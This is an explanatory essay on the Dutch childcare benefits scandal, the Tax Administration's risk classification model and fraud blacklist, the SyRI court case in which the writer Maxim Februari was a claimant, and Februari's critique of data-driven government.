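# Maxim Februari on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and data-driven fraud detection

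## What happened in the benefits scandal, and who is Maxim Februari?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the Tax Administration (Belastingdienst) wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefit, often in sums that ruined them. Most of the harm dates from the 2010s. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021, and the state is still paying compensation. The Tax Administration used a self-learning model to pick applications for checking, and it kept an internal register of people it linked to fraud. The scandal has become a standard example in arguments about what governments should leave to computers. The writer Maxim Februari was making such arguments in the Netherlands years before the scandal became public.

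*Maxim Februari*, a short profile by the Dutch royal academy of arts and sciences (KNAW), describes Februari (born 1963) as a philosopher, lawyer and art historian. He earned his doctorate at Tilburg University in 2000 with a book that was part novel and part treatise on economics and ethics. He writes a column for the national newspaper NRC. His honours include the Heldring prize for columnists and the P.C. Hooft prize, one of the highest Dutch literary awards. His novel *Klont* (2017) is about a society dominated by its data. Since 2014 he has argued that data-driven fraud detection endangers the rule of law as well as privacy. He was also a claimant in the lawsuit over SyRI, a separate state system that linked government files to find welfare fraud.

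The rule of law, in Dutch *rechtsstaat*, is the principle that all power in the state is subject to law. A tax inspector may act against someone only if the law authorizes it, and an independent judge can enforce that limit. Februari adds that the rule of law is more than a set of rules and aims at justice. This matters because officials did much of the damage in the benefits scandal while applying the law as they understood it.

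### From advance payments to a fallen cabinet

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for formal childcare. Since 2005 the benefits branch of the Tax Administration has granted it, paid it out and reclaimed it. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), put the number of households receiving it at about 583,000 and explained why the scheme was open to abuse. Parents apply for costs they have only just incurred or still expect. The branch pays an advance within eight weeks, before it can check the claim. If a later check finds an error, the branch reclaims money that the family has usually already spent. Politicians deliberately chose this arrangement when they set up the scheme.

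From 2011 the branch shifted its attention towards fraud, partly because politicians wanted it to. Then, in the so-called Bulgarian fraud, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. In 2013 the Tax Administration set up a special team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to go after people who organised fraud for others. It usually targeted childcare organisations. Parents who had placed their children with a suspect organisation could now come under suspicion as a group.

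A family's trouble typically began when payments stopped and a request for documents arrived. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents could be faulted for a missing signature on the childcare contract, or for paying their own contribution late or incompletely. Under the all-or-nothing rule, which was an interpretation of the law, parents who failed to meet one condition had to repay the whole benefit. Small faults therefore produced very large debts, due immediately in a lump sum. Parents who asked which document was missing or what they had got wrong often received no answer. Some lost their jobs or homes. Amnesty International also points to a bad incentive inside the Tax Administration, which had to show that the money it seized covered the cost of its fraud detection.

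In 2017 the National Ombudsman publicly criticised the branch's treatment of parents as disproportionately harsh. The case reached a wider public in 2018, and an official advisory committee later concluded that the branch had knowingly sought the limits of enforcement and crossed them. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee held parliament and the administrative judges responsible as well as the Tax Administration. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021. A full parliamentary inquiry followed, which also covered fraud policy more generally. In February 2024 it published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") and warned that the same thing could happen again.

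### The count of victims in 2026

By 31 December 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), the progress report of the state secretary in charge of redress. An early estimate had put the number of affected parents at some 26,000. The government had paid 43,301 of the recognised victims at least €30,000, the legal minimum. Above that minimum, the amount depends on the case: 25 per cent of the sum the parent lost, for material harm, and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted, for distress. The average award was €40,418, though some 26,500 parents received only the minimum. The whole operation has a budget of about €11.3 billion.

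Sources disagree about how many of the 43,753 recognised victims the state really wronged. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports on an NRC investigation in which seven people close to the assessments said that 20,000 or more parents were wrongly recognised. Palmen rejected this in July in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Part of the dispute concerns parents who supposedly never answered the Tax Administration's letters. Palmen argued that the mailing records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied. According to Palmen, only a complete reassessment of every file could settle the matter, but Palmen refuses to order one. The official figure is therefore best read as the number of people recognised under a deliberately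 generous scheme. Even if NRC's sources are right, up to about 24,000 people would still have been rightly recognised.

Redress is also far from finished. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had asked for compensation for further damage, such as lost income or a lost house. The government aims to pay everyone by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that the government will probably miss that date, and that each year of delay costs about €200 million. More people may also have a claim. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government on 3 December about a judgment, published on 25 November, in which the court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children.

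### A rule, a model and a list

The Tax Administration used three different tools in the benefits scandal, though people often speak of "the algorithm" as if there were only one. A computer applied fixed rules, a model chose whom to check, and a list marked people as suspect. A family could be affected by one of these and not the others.

A computer applies fixed rules to the applicant's details to work out the entitlement and draft a decision, which goes out automatically unless something holds it back. Using nationality at this stage is legitimate, because a foreigner's right to benefit depends on lawful residence, and the grounds for that depend partly on nationality. A fixed rule can be brutal, as the all-or-nothing rule was, but it is the same for everybody. A parent or lawyer can in principle read and dispute it, whether a clerk or a computer applies it.

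### How the risk classification model chose applications

The risk classification model, in use from 2013, worked differently. No official wrote down what made an application suspicious. The model derived that from past cases, and the data protection authority's report allows a fairly exact reconstruction:

1. Staff supplied examples of applications that had turned out to be correct and examples that had turned out to be incorrect.
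2. Training on these examples produced a scorecard, with a few dozen indicators (the distance between home and childcare, for instance) and a number of points for each.
3. Each month the software ran the applications against the scorecard and turned the points into a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher it scored.
4. The highest scorers went to staff for a manual check. One employee spoke of the top hundred. The branch itself described the cut-off as, in principle, everything above 0.8, topped up with the highest scores below that.
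5. A member of staff examined the application and often asked the parent for documents. Meanwhile the branch could hold back the payment.

If the figure of a hundred a month is right, the model sent about 1,200 applications a year to manual checking. It did not refuse anyone benefit or label anyone a fraudster. The director of the benefits branch told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the model was meant to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later, which is a reasonable aim. The weak point was the handover to an employee, who, the authority established, could not see which indicators had produced the score. An official who does not know why an application was selected cannot explain the selection to the parent, and may well assume that there was a good reason for it.

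One of the model's indicators was whether an applicant was Dutch or non-Dutch. Being non-Dutch raised the score, though it could not produce a high score by itself. The Tax Administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, and the authority could confirm this from documents for March 2016 to October 2018. Contrary to many accounts, the model did not use second nationality, so a Dutch citizen who also held a Moroccan passport counted as Dutch. The branch did keep old records of second nationalities, which was a separate violation. Lawful residence would have been relevant to entitlement, but the scorecards had no indicator for it. The authority judged the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory both in the model and in the search for organised fraud, where staff had in two cases looked up every applicant of a particular nationality.

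A low income also raised an applicant's score. It made the consequences worse too, because poorer families receive a larger benefit and therefore have more to repay if the full amount is reclaimed. Amnesty International argues that the two disadvantages compounded each other, because the people hit hardest by the enforcement policies were poor and often belonged to an ethnic minority. According to Palmen, the Dutch human rights institute had ruled on 31 complaints of racial discrimination from parents by the end of 2025. It found indirect discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one and none in three.

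A model that trains on the results of its own selections can also increase a bias, which Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls a "discriminatory loop". In an invented example, a thousand Dutch and a thousand non-Dutch people apply, and one in ten in each group has made a mistake. Staff check 100 of the Dutch applicants and find 10 mistakes, and check 200 of the non-Dutch applicants and find 20. If the unchecked applications are then labelled correct in the training set, non-Dutch applicants look twice as risky as Dutch ones, they get more points on the next scorecard, and staff check even more of them.

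Whether this happened, and how badly, depends on how the branch put its training set together. If the set contained only checked applications, the error rate in the example is 10 per cent for both groups and there is no loop, unless staff also search harder through the files of non-Dutch parents. When the branch retrained the model in 2018, the nationality indicator no longer had any predictive value and dropped off the scorecard, which is evidence against a runaway loop. The question probably can't be answered for the early years, because nobody documented the training rounds before March 2016.

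### The blacklist

The list was the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or "fraud signalling facility", which the Tax Administration used from November 2013 until February 2020. Staff entered "signals" about people, which required no sophisticated software. These included established fraud, but also mere suspicions of tax or benefit fraud, and requests for information from other government bodies. Signals carried over from an older system went back to 2000. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) investigated the register and counted half a million signals about at least 244,273 people. The register also included about 30,000 entrepreneurs, which gives the usual total of roughly 270,000.

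Getting off the list was harder than getting on it. When an inquiry cleared someone, staff often failed to record the result, so the suspicion stayed on the list. The entries could include nationality, medical details and criminal records. Staff elsewhere in the Tax Administration consulted the register when they assessed tax returns and benefit applications, decided on fines and drew up risk models. An unproven tip could therefore affect decisions about someone for years. Some people on the list could not get a payment plan or debt restructuring, and did not know that a register had anything to do with it.

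The data protection authority fined the Tax Administration twice. The first fine, €2.75 million in December 2021, was for the handling of nationality in childcare benefit. The second, in April 2022, was for the FSV and came to €3.7 million. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, breaks the second fine down into six violations:

| Violation | Fine |
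|---|---|
| No basis in law for the register | €1,000,000 |
| No specific purpose set in advance | €750,000 |
| Incorrect and outdated information | €750,000 |
| Inadequate security | €500,000 |
| Waiting over a year to consult the internal privacy supervisor | €450,000 |
| Keeping data far too long | €250,000 |

The largest item is a clear rule-of-law failing, because for more than six years a public body exercised a power over citizens that no statute had given it. Some of the parents in the benefits scandal were on the list, but DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the list covered far more than benefits. The authority set the higher fine because more people were affected.

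## Why did Februari go to court over SyRI, and what did the judges decide?

The minister of social affairs ran SyRI under statutory powers to look for both tax fraud and benefit fraud. Februari attacked it in his NRC column of 7 October 2014, a month after the government had issued the detailed rules. "Totalitarianism is spreading across the country", he wrote (translation from The Correspondent, 2020). He added that not one politician showed any concern.

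Februari's main complaint was that a judge would never be able to see how the state carried out the law. A judge can normally compare what an official did with what the statute allows, but cannot do so if officials choose people by a secret calculation. Privacy worried him less. He wrote that he had never heard anyone say in 1989 that the East Germans revolted because they had so little privacy.

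He had a point about the politicians. *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter* (Çapkurt and Schuurmans, 2021) recounts that parliament passed the SyRI law in 2013 without a debate. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, objected that almost any personal data could go into the system and that undisclosed risk models could lead to a "fishing expedition". The data protection authority advised the minister against the plan. Members of parliament mostly wanted to know whether the law would cost more than it brought in through fines. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, who had once been a privacy researcher, replied that the rules listed the permitted data exhaustively and required every participating body to check that its data were necessary.

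### How SyRI worked

The technique was older than the law. In 2005 a project called Waterproof began comparing water consumption with the declared living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. After criticism from the data protection authority, investigators moved such work into an environment they called the "black box", which they used until 2010. The later legislation put the practice on a statutory footing. The Hague District Court (2020) set out the procedure in its judgment:

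1. Two or more public bodies formed a partnership and asked the minister to use SyRI for a particular project. Municipalities, the national social insurance agencies, the Tax Administration, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could all do so.
2. The partners supplied their files. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, among them work, fines, taxes, property, housing, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. On health care, the only permitted item was whether someone had insurance.
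3. A separate foundation, the Inlichtingenbureau, linked the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
4. Software compared the coded data with a risk model. Each indicator carried points, and the less likely a circumstance was to occur, the more points it carried. A score above a fixed threshold was a potential hit.
5. The foundation restored the real names behind the hits and passed them to analysts at the social affairs inspectorate, who decided which were worth investigating.
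6. The minister sent the partners a risk report on each person or company that remained, and kept it in a register for up to two years. The police and public prosecutors could ask for it too.

The State gave a few examples of what might raise suspicion. One was a person who received social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance at the rate for married couples. An older example, from the parliamentary papers, was someone who had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registered a number of vehicles within a short time. The State kept the real indicators secret because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour to them.

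The State said SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and, unlike the Tax Administration's risk classification model, did not learn from data. The judges accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time. But they said they could not check the State's description, and that the law allowed self-learning methods to be used later.

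People whose data went into SyRI might never find out. The minister had to announce each project in the Government Gazette, and municipalities could send residents a model letter, but nobody had to tell people that a risk report about them existed. People could ask what the register held on them, but they would first have to suspect that it held something. In a spring 2019 interview with Amnesty International, Februari described this as the government becoming ever harder to approach and understand.

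A risk report could do harm even though it did not take away anyone's benefit and officials could not use it as the sole basis for an enforcement decision. Çapkurt and Schuurmans cite psychological research on how people weigh evidence to argue that an investigator who first learns that someone is a fraud risk will interpret all later information with that in mind, and is less likely to look for an innocent explanation.

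### What the projects found

Officials used SyRI sparingly. They used it or its forerunners in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, and started five more from 2015 onwards. "Totalitarianism" therefore describes the powers in the law better than it describes how officials had used them.

In two poor neighbourhoods of Rotterdam, the government examined 12,000 addresses and the software marked 1,263 of them as suspicious, roughly one in ten. The second figure seems to be the number of hits from the automated stage, so it does not show how much fraud there was. In Capelle aan den IJssel, a town next to Rotterdam, investigators found no fraud by 62 of the 113 people SyRI had flagged, according to ministry figures reported by Amnesty International.

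The figures show that 62 people in a town of modest size came under suspicion without any fraud coming to light. Amnesty International concludes that the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the cases, but this is a little hasty, because a risk report marks someone as worth investigating. A method that is right in 45 per cent of cases might be far better than picking addresses at random. To judge it, one would need to know how many frauds a random check of the same streets would have found, and how serious they were.

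### From a column to a lawsuit

The lawsuit began with the Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, a civil rights platform chaired by the privacy researcher Tijmen Wisman. Its members had been discussing SyRI since 2014. The human rights lawyer Jelle Klaas thought SyRI was a good subject for strategic litigation, in which claimants seek to change a law or policy rather than only settle their own dispute. Other claimants included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the foundation Privacy First, an association of psychotherapy practices and a national council of benefit clients.

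The platform also wanted well-known people, to draw attention to a subject that is hard to picture. Februari was an obvious choice because of his column, and he agreed after meeting Wisman in an Amsterdam café. The novelist Tommy Wieringa, who had attacked the state's methods in a public lecture, also joined. The coalition served its summons in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined the case that September.

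Alongside the case, the coalition ran a campaign called "Suspect until Proven Otherwise". Wieringa said on a talk show that he felt as if the walls of his house were made of glass. In June 2019 the FNV held a meeting with about 80 residents of the Rotterdam neighbourhoods, and two weeks later the mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, stopped the project there. This was the campaigners' first success, and it came from political pressure, although they had gone to court because they thought it was too late for that. Philip Alston, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief which warned that such systems threatened the rights of the poorest in particular.

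### The judgment of 5 February 2020

The judges decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Its second paragraph allows a state to interfere with private life if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity requires a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion.

The Hague District Court agreed with the State on the aim of fighting fraud, because social security depends on solidarity and fraud undermines it. The State put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between half a billion and a billion euros, and the claimants did not dispute the figures. The judges even held that the government should use new technology against fraud, and they rejected the argument that the State first had to prove that SyRI worked.

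The judges found that the law did not strike a fair balance. Neither the legislation nor the State's lawyers had specified which facts pointed to a raised risk, what kind of algorithm the model used or how it had been validated. The judges therefore could not verify that the model was a "simple decision tree", and they found it difficult to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report.

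The judges were also worried about bias. The State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and with so much data there was a risk of unintended links to low income or a migration background. Because the model was secret, the judges found that nobody could establish whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate. The analysts' manual check did not solve this, because their method of selection was secret too. The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

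The last problem was that no independent reviewer assessed a project as a whole before it began. Each body checked only whether its own files were necessary. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, but left in force the more general article that lets public bodies share data in partnerships. It also refused to order the State to destroy all the data or publish the risk models, and referred the claimants to the administrative courts for the models.

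### Why the court turned Februari away

The court first declared the claims of Februari and Wieringa inadmissible. Dutch law allows an organisation to sue for the interests that its statutes protect, and four of the organisations qualified. An individual needs a sufficiently concrete and personal interest. The two writers had serious concerns about SyRI, but they had presented no facts that made a connection between SyRI and their own lives plausible. The possibility that anybody's data might end up in a project was not enough. The judges therefore did not consider the two men's request to forbid the State to process their data in SyRI.

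Februari had described a similar obstacle a year earlier in an interview with Amnesty International. He said that individuals could not then resist the authorities looking at their neighbourhood, for example. According to the same interview, the State's lawyer argued that individual complaints were inadmissible because the government looked at groups. The court did not adopt that argument but gave the narrower reason that these two people had not shown that SyRI affected them.

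This leaves individuals more room to bring a claim than Februari's complaint suggests. A resident of one of the screened Rotterdam neighbourhoods could have cited the announcement in the Government Gazette to argue that the project included their data. Februari lived in the small town of Buren and had no comparable evidence. No resident of the screened neighbourhoods was among the claimants, so it is unclear whether the court would have accepted that argument. Even a resident could not easily have found out whether the software had flagged them, and the secrecy would have made any harm hard to prove.

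In a commentary on the judgment, the law professor Egbert Dommering (2020) found it striking that no individual was left in a case about protecting the privacy of individuals. People who had suffered from SyRI were missing altogether. He saw the same pattern in European cases on mass surveillance, where organisations sue on behalf of large numbers of citizens.

Someone who had lost a benefit after a risk report could still challenge that decision. Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020) thought that, after the ruling, a request to reopen the case was worth trying but might not succeed. The decision formally rests on evidence that investigators gathered after the report, and that evidence may be sound. Februari's complaint holds up well here, because the person can dispute the evidence but the dispute doesn't cover why they were investigated.

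### Did the ruling answer his objection?

The judges' reasoning was close to Februari's 2014 column, in which he had warned that a judge would be unable to see how the state carried out the law. The three judges wrote that they could not assess the State's account of its own system. Çapkurt and Schuurmans think the most important lesson of the case is that, without openness about the models and indicators, a court cannot test whether there is a fair balance. But the ruling also counts against the more pessimistic part of Februari's warning, because the judges made their inability to see inside SyRI a ground for striking down the law.

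The legal reasoning fits his objection less well. The judges did not decide whether the SyRI law was clear and foreseeable enough to count as a proper legal basis, the part of Article 8 closest to his concern. They also did not decide whether it violated the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy in Articles 6 and 13 of the Convention. A finding on either right would have directly addressed whether citizens and courts can hold such a system to account. The ruling protects the interest in accountability only as far as it forms part of private life.

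The Convention does not list transparency as a separate safeguard, so the judges took the principle from European Union data protection law and read it into Article 8. Dommering calls this circular. He argues that EU law may offer more protection than the Convention, but that this does not change what the Convention itself requires, and that the court should have found a breach of EU law as well. Çapkurt and Schuurmans welcome the wider reading because it gives citizens stronger protection. The disagreement barely affects Februari's case, since Dommering also considers the SyRI law unlawful.

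Bastiaans and colleagues say Dutch civil procedure might have allowed the State to show its models to the judges in confidence. They can well imagine that the law would have failed even then, because safeguards for such sensitive data belong in the legislation itself. If the State had won by doing this, the judges would have seen how officials carried out the law, as Februari wanted, but a flagged person would have been no better able to contest the report.

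The court could also review SyRI only because it was set out in law. Çapkurt and Schuurmans contrast it with the Tax Administration's blacklist, the FSV, which no coalition could have challenged in court while its existence was unknown outside the organisation.

### No appeal, and a new law

Wisman said in a statement published by Privacy First that the claimants had been "vindicated today on all major fundamental points". This goes too far, because the court accepted the purpose of SyRI and the need for it, found that the law did not allow unstructured data collection, and held that risk profiling is not unlawful in itself. Commentators disagreed about the ruling's practical effect. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* refers to SyRI's demise, but Dommering wrote that the ruling had not stopped the system, because the State was considering a version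 with more safeguards. The ruling removed the legal basis for SyRI in its existing form but left the government free to try again with a better law.

On 23 April 2020 the state secretary for social affairs informed parliament that the government would not appeal, which made the judgment final. Within a few months the government introduced the bill for the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs), a law on data processing by partnerships of public bodies. Bastiaans and colleagues say it gives several SyRI-like arrangements a legal basis. This time members of parliament asked, among other things, what the government had learned from the SyRI case and how it would keep a court from striking down this law too. The Senate passed the bill in June 2024, and the Wgs took effect in 2025.

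## What does Februari think is lost when the state judges people by data?

With the Wgs, the government has a new statute for linking files, but Februari objects to the way the state judges people by data whether or not parliament has approved it. He set out his reasons in the spring 2019 interview with Amnesty International, which took place before the SyRI ruling and is largely about SyRI. He did so again in the book *Doe zelf normaal* (2023) and in a lecture in September 2025, both about automated government in general.

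### Data that somebody chose

The Amnesty interviewer asked Februari what could be wrong with a targeted search for fraud. He answered that the question assumes the software is objective, "a dry fact machine". Some officials believe that, he said, but people make the data: "Someone has chosen them." The interviewer adds, without quoting him, that deciding what to measure and count often involves a value judgment. If officials present the output as plain fact, nobody discusses that judgment.

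Februari's example was software that Amazon used to rate job applications with one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of applications, nearly all from men, and it rarely picked women. Amazon tried to correct the bias, failed and abandoned the system. Februari also argued that when companies promise to "optimise" health or performance, somebody has to decide what a good life is, but "optimise" sounds so unpolitical that opponents have hardly any argument left.

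The basic claim is hard to dispute. In *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, an inaugural lecture on legislation and digital government, Lokin (2026) also says that people choose the input data and the indicators for models that learn from past cases. The Tax Administration's risk classification model is one of the examples in the literature Lokin cites.

The best objection is that officials are biased too, and software may be easier to check than the people it replaces. When an inspector picks files by hand, the hunches behind those choices aren't written down. The data protection authority could find the nationality indicator because it was on a scorecard.

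This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that removing the software would make selection neutral. But it doesn't contradict Februari, who denied that software is objective and did not say that officials are. A bad indicator also affects more applications than a prejudiced inspector does, because it is applied to all of them in every monthly run and not only to the files on one desk.

Some critics go further. In *Nadia Benaissa (Bits of Freedom): 'Algoritmes versterken vooroordelen'*, Prins (2026) reports a digital rights campaigner's view that algorithms reinforce prejudice. To show that, one would have to compare the software's choices with those officials would have made without it, not just point out that people chose the data.

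### What a profile leaves out

Februari told Amnesty that people "lose their individuality" when the state judges them by data, because it judges profiles rather than individual people. A profile consists of features that many people share, so everyone with the same features gets the same score. He assumes that a just decision must also consider how a person differs from others with those features.

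The obvious objection is that statutes generalise too. Pension law sets an age that applies regardless of whether a particular 66-year-old is tired of working. Treating like cases alike is part of the rule of law, and computers are good at it. Lokin discusses Stavros Zouridis's 2000 dissertation on student grants and traffic fines, areas where the government makes huge numbers of decisions. Zouridis concluded that automation can serve legality, legal certainty and formal equality, but he also thought it threatened the openness of statutory rules, meaning the room they leave for weighing interests in an individual case.

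So Februari cannot object to general categories as such, but his complaint is stronger against profiles than against fixed rules. Suppose parents receive childcare benefit only if they work. Parliament chose that condition, and a parent who works can prove that they do. Now suppose a model raises the risk score of parents who live far from the nursery, because such parents made more mistakes in the past. Distance is not a condition for the benefit, and these parents can't refute it, since they do live far away. They would have to show that they are unlike the other parents who live far away, which nobody has asked them to do.

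Februari's argument is weaker when a profile only decides whom to check. A random check takes even less account of the individual, yet few people would call it unjust. The official who opens the file can, in principle, still consider the person as an individual. How serious the loss is depends on what happens next, such as whether payments stop during the check or the suspicion stays on record.

### The bus and the gate

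Februari's most original argument is a defence of lawbreaking. "Breaking the law is of great importance to the rule of law," he told Amnesty. He said that same-sex marriage would never have come about if nobody had broken the laws on sexual morality, and that women could only emancipate themselves by breaking the law. According to the interviewer, his nightmare is a society in which people can neither break nor question the rules, which are written into unreadable algorithms.

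A black woman deliberately breaks a law that forbids her to sit at the front of a bus. To punish her, the authorities have to say in court which law she broke, and the public can see what that law does to a person. People begin to ask whether it should exist.

A Moroccan boy holds his travel card against a station gate, and the gate stays shut because of an algorithm that nobody understands. If he jumps over it and the police arrest him, he cannot explain that the data are unfair to people of his origin, because he does not know why it stayed shut. Jumping over the gate is also an offence in itself, so the court can deal with that without ever discussing why he was refused entry.

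The boy is stopped by a physical barrier for a secret reason, and the secrecy harms him more than the barrier. If the operator published a rule that people with an unpaid fine may not travel, he could challenge the refusal in court without jumping the gate. Februari's own example of same-sex marriage supports this. Two men could not marry in defiance of the old law, because the registrar would turn them away, as the gate does the boy. But everybody knew the rule, so campaigners could challenge it in court and in parliament. Februari could answer that there would have been no campaigners if earlier generations had not broken the morality laws.

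The boy lacks contestability, the possibility for a person to know the rule or judgment applied to them and to challenge it. The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Februari describes in his book as always right, connects contestability with the written word. In *Computationeel tegenspel*, she argues that the principles of the rule of law depend on the flexibility of natural language, and that legal certainty combines predictability with contestability. Two lawyers can read the same article of law differently, and a judge has to choose between their readings. With a program, somebody has already made that choice before it runs.

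Even the SyRI ruling, less than a year after the interview, did not fully allow the kind of debate that the woman on the bus could start about the content of a rule. SyRI disappeared without the public learning what its indicators were, so there was still no debate about whether they were fair.

### Rules that enforce themselves

In *Doe zelf normaal* (roughly "act normal yourself"), Februari turns these concerns into a general theory of data-driven steering (*datasturing*), the governing of behaviour through data and code instead of publicly debated law. An advisory council had also used the term in October 2021, when it told the Dutch Senate that data-driven steering was increasingly a black box, according to the Senate's record (Eerste Kamer, 2021).

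Van Ommeren (2024), in *Recht zonder ziel* ("Law without a soul"), explains that Februari's central question is whether people still have a say in their legal and moral norms, or whether those norms now emerge from large amounts of data. Februari wants people to settle them through what he calls an "embodied conversation" in ordinary human language. Arie Graafland (2023), reviewing the book for the opinion site Wynia's Week, says this can happen in places such as courtrooms, parliament, cafés and reading clubs.

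The other part concerns enforcement. "Code steers our behaviour more effectively than a law," Februari writes in the introduction, in a line Laura de Vries quotes in her review for the social-liberal journal Idee (2023). His example is a supermarket trolley with a sensor that stops it from leaving the grounds. During Hurricane Katrina, people used trolleys beyond the grounds to help them flee. Someone in an emergency can ignore a notice on the wall and explain later, but a sensor that locks the wheels would stop the trolley even in a flood.

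In *Give us a break*, its English summary of the book, the Dutch literature fund Letterenfonds raises the same question about technology that prevents cars from speeding: is a law still a law if nobody can break it? Februari fears that coercion will replace law. Under an ordinary law, people can decide whether to comply and a judge can later consider their reasons, but neither is possible when a device prevents the act.

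This is also why Februari thinks that protecting privacy does not restore legal protection. Graafland explains the argument with the QR code that served as an entry pass during the coronavirus pandemic. Even if citizens' data are kept private, digital technology changes how a government imposes and enforces its rules. A pass could protect privacy perfectly by showing the doorman only a green or red light, but someone who wrongly got a red light would still be left outside, with nobody there who could hear their case. The trolley is an even clearer example, because its sensor needs no information about the person pushing it.

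One objection is that barriers such as fences and locks have always enforced rules, and a legislature may have good reasons to use them. *Harde Lessen* (Leenes, 2010), an inaugural lecture at Tilburg, is described in its subtitle as a defence of technology as a means of regulation. If parliament debates speed limiters and makes them compulsory, the norm comes from the public process that Februari wants, and engineers could add an override for emergencies. The objection works for cases like this, but not where a norm has no public origin.

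Private companies often set such norms. De Vries reports that Februari follows the constitutional lawyer Reijer Passchier in arguing that technology companies increasingly make the rules people live by. Passchier told Knapen (2026), in the interview *Jurist holt achter AI aan, maar zou er eigenlijk wakker van moeten*, that he was not sure the democratic rule of law would survive the power of Big Tech.

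Lawyers took the book seriously. Before it came out, the Amsterdam debating centre De Balie planned an evening around excerpts from it, with Hildebrandt among the speakers (COHUBICOL, *Hildebrandt participates in debate on smart technologies and climate change*, 2023). Van Ommeren, who chairs the Dutch association for legislation, calls this kind of thinking doom-laden but sees ample reason to pay attention to it. Van Ommeren also credits Februari with reviving an idea that had dropped out of legal debate, that of a legal community whose members decide together how they should behave. Graafland admired the book but had less confidence in the courts than Februari, and thought they had become too political on climate.

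### Can justice be computed?

Students sometimes ask Februari whether engineers could build justice into a system "by design". He said no in Februari (2025), in *Opening Week van de Rechtsstaat*, the lecture he gave on 9 September 2025 to open a week of events about the rule of law. Over the centuries, he said, the law had restrained men with muscles and given power to people who read, write and weigh things up. Now the people who calculate were taking over. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

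1. The rule of law is more than a sum of rules. It is a state and a society in which justice prevails, and neither statutes nor computer code can pin justice down.
2. To automate something, people have to reduce it to information that a machine can process by fixed laws. They leave out whatever does not fit.
3. The pursuit of justice is the work of a moral community, and justice arises between people.
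4. Machines do not belong to that community, because they do not care how people are doing. "They are just not that into us," he said.
5. Machines can therefore make decisions, but not just decisions.

In the same lecture, Februari complained that heavy packages of rules had brought the country to a standstill, and that being able to write is no reason to board up the world with text. So the second step counts against rigid statutes as well as computers. It also fits programs that apply fixed rules better than it fits newer systems. Lokin discusses generative AI, which produces text from probabilities and does not need anyone to write a rule for every case. Such a system can write a reasoned assessment of a family's hardship. People can test whether the assessment is good, and Februari does not show that it must be bad.

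A different objection applies to the fourth step. Statutes, like computers, don't care about anyone and don't belong to the moral community. People who do belong to it write the statutes and answer for them, and they could do the same for a computer program. If a program pays a parent the right amount on time, the parent has what justice requires, even though the program doesn't care about the parent. Februari can deny this only by defining a just decision as one that requires human concern, and then his conclusion follows largely from his definition.

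According to Lokin, the welfare state has too many rules and serves too many people for officials to apply the rules by hand. They cannot talk to each of the hundreds of thousands of households that receive childcare benefit before every payment.

The argument is much stronger as a claim about responsibility. A parent who says that a correct application of the rules will ruin them is asking someone to judge whether to make an exception. Someone has to be able to hear that request and be answerable for the outcome. Computers can still handle routine payments under this argument, but someone must have the authority to override the computer's result.

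### Audits and better drafting

Governments can respond to the worry about chosen data by auditing their models. An auditor can examine the indicators, test whether errors fall more heavily on one group, and order changes. But the researcher Van Schie told Werkend NL (2022) that nobody can check an algorithm with a checklist, because what matters is the underlying choices: whether the data are reliable and up to date, whether the sources are comparable, and whether staff use the system as intended. A good audit therefore has to examine those choices too.

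The government might not carry out such audits. The software developer Bert Hubert argues that it almost never follows its own rules on cloud services, AI and other algorithms. As evidence, Hubert (2025), in *Ga niet kapot aan je eigen overheid*, cites the Dutch Court of Audit's finding that two-thirds of government cloud projects lacked the compulsory risk assessment. The finding concerns cloud services, so it is only indirect evidence of how officials handle risk models.

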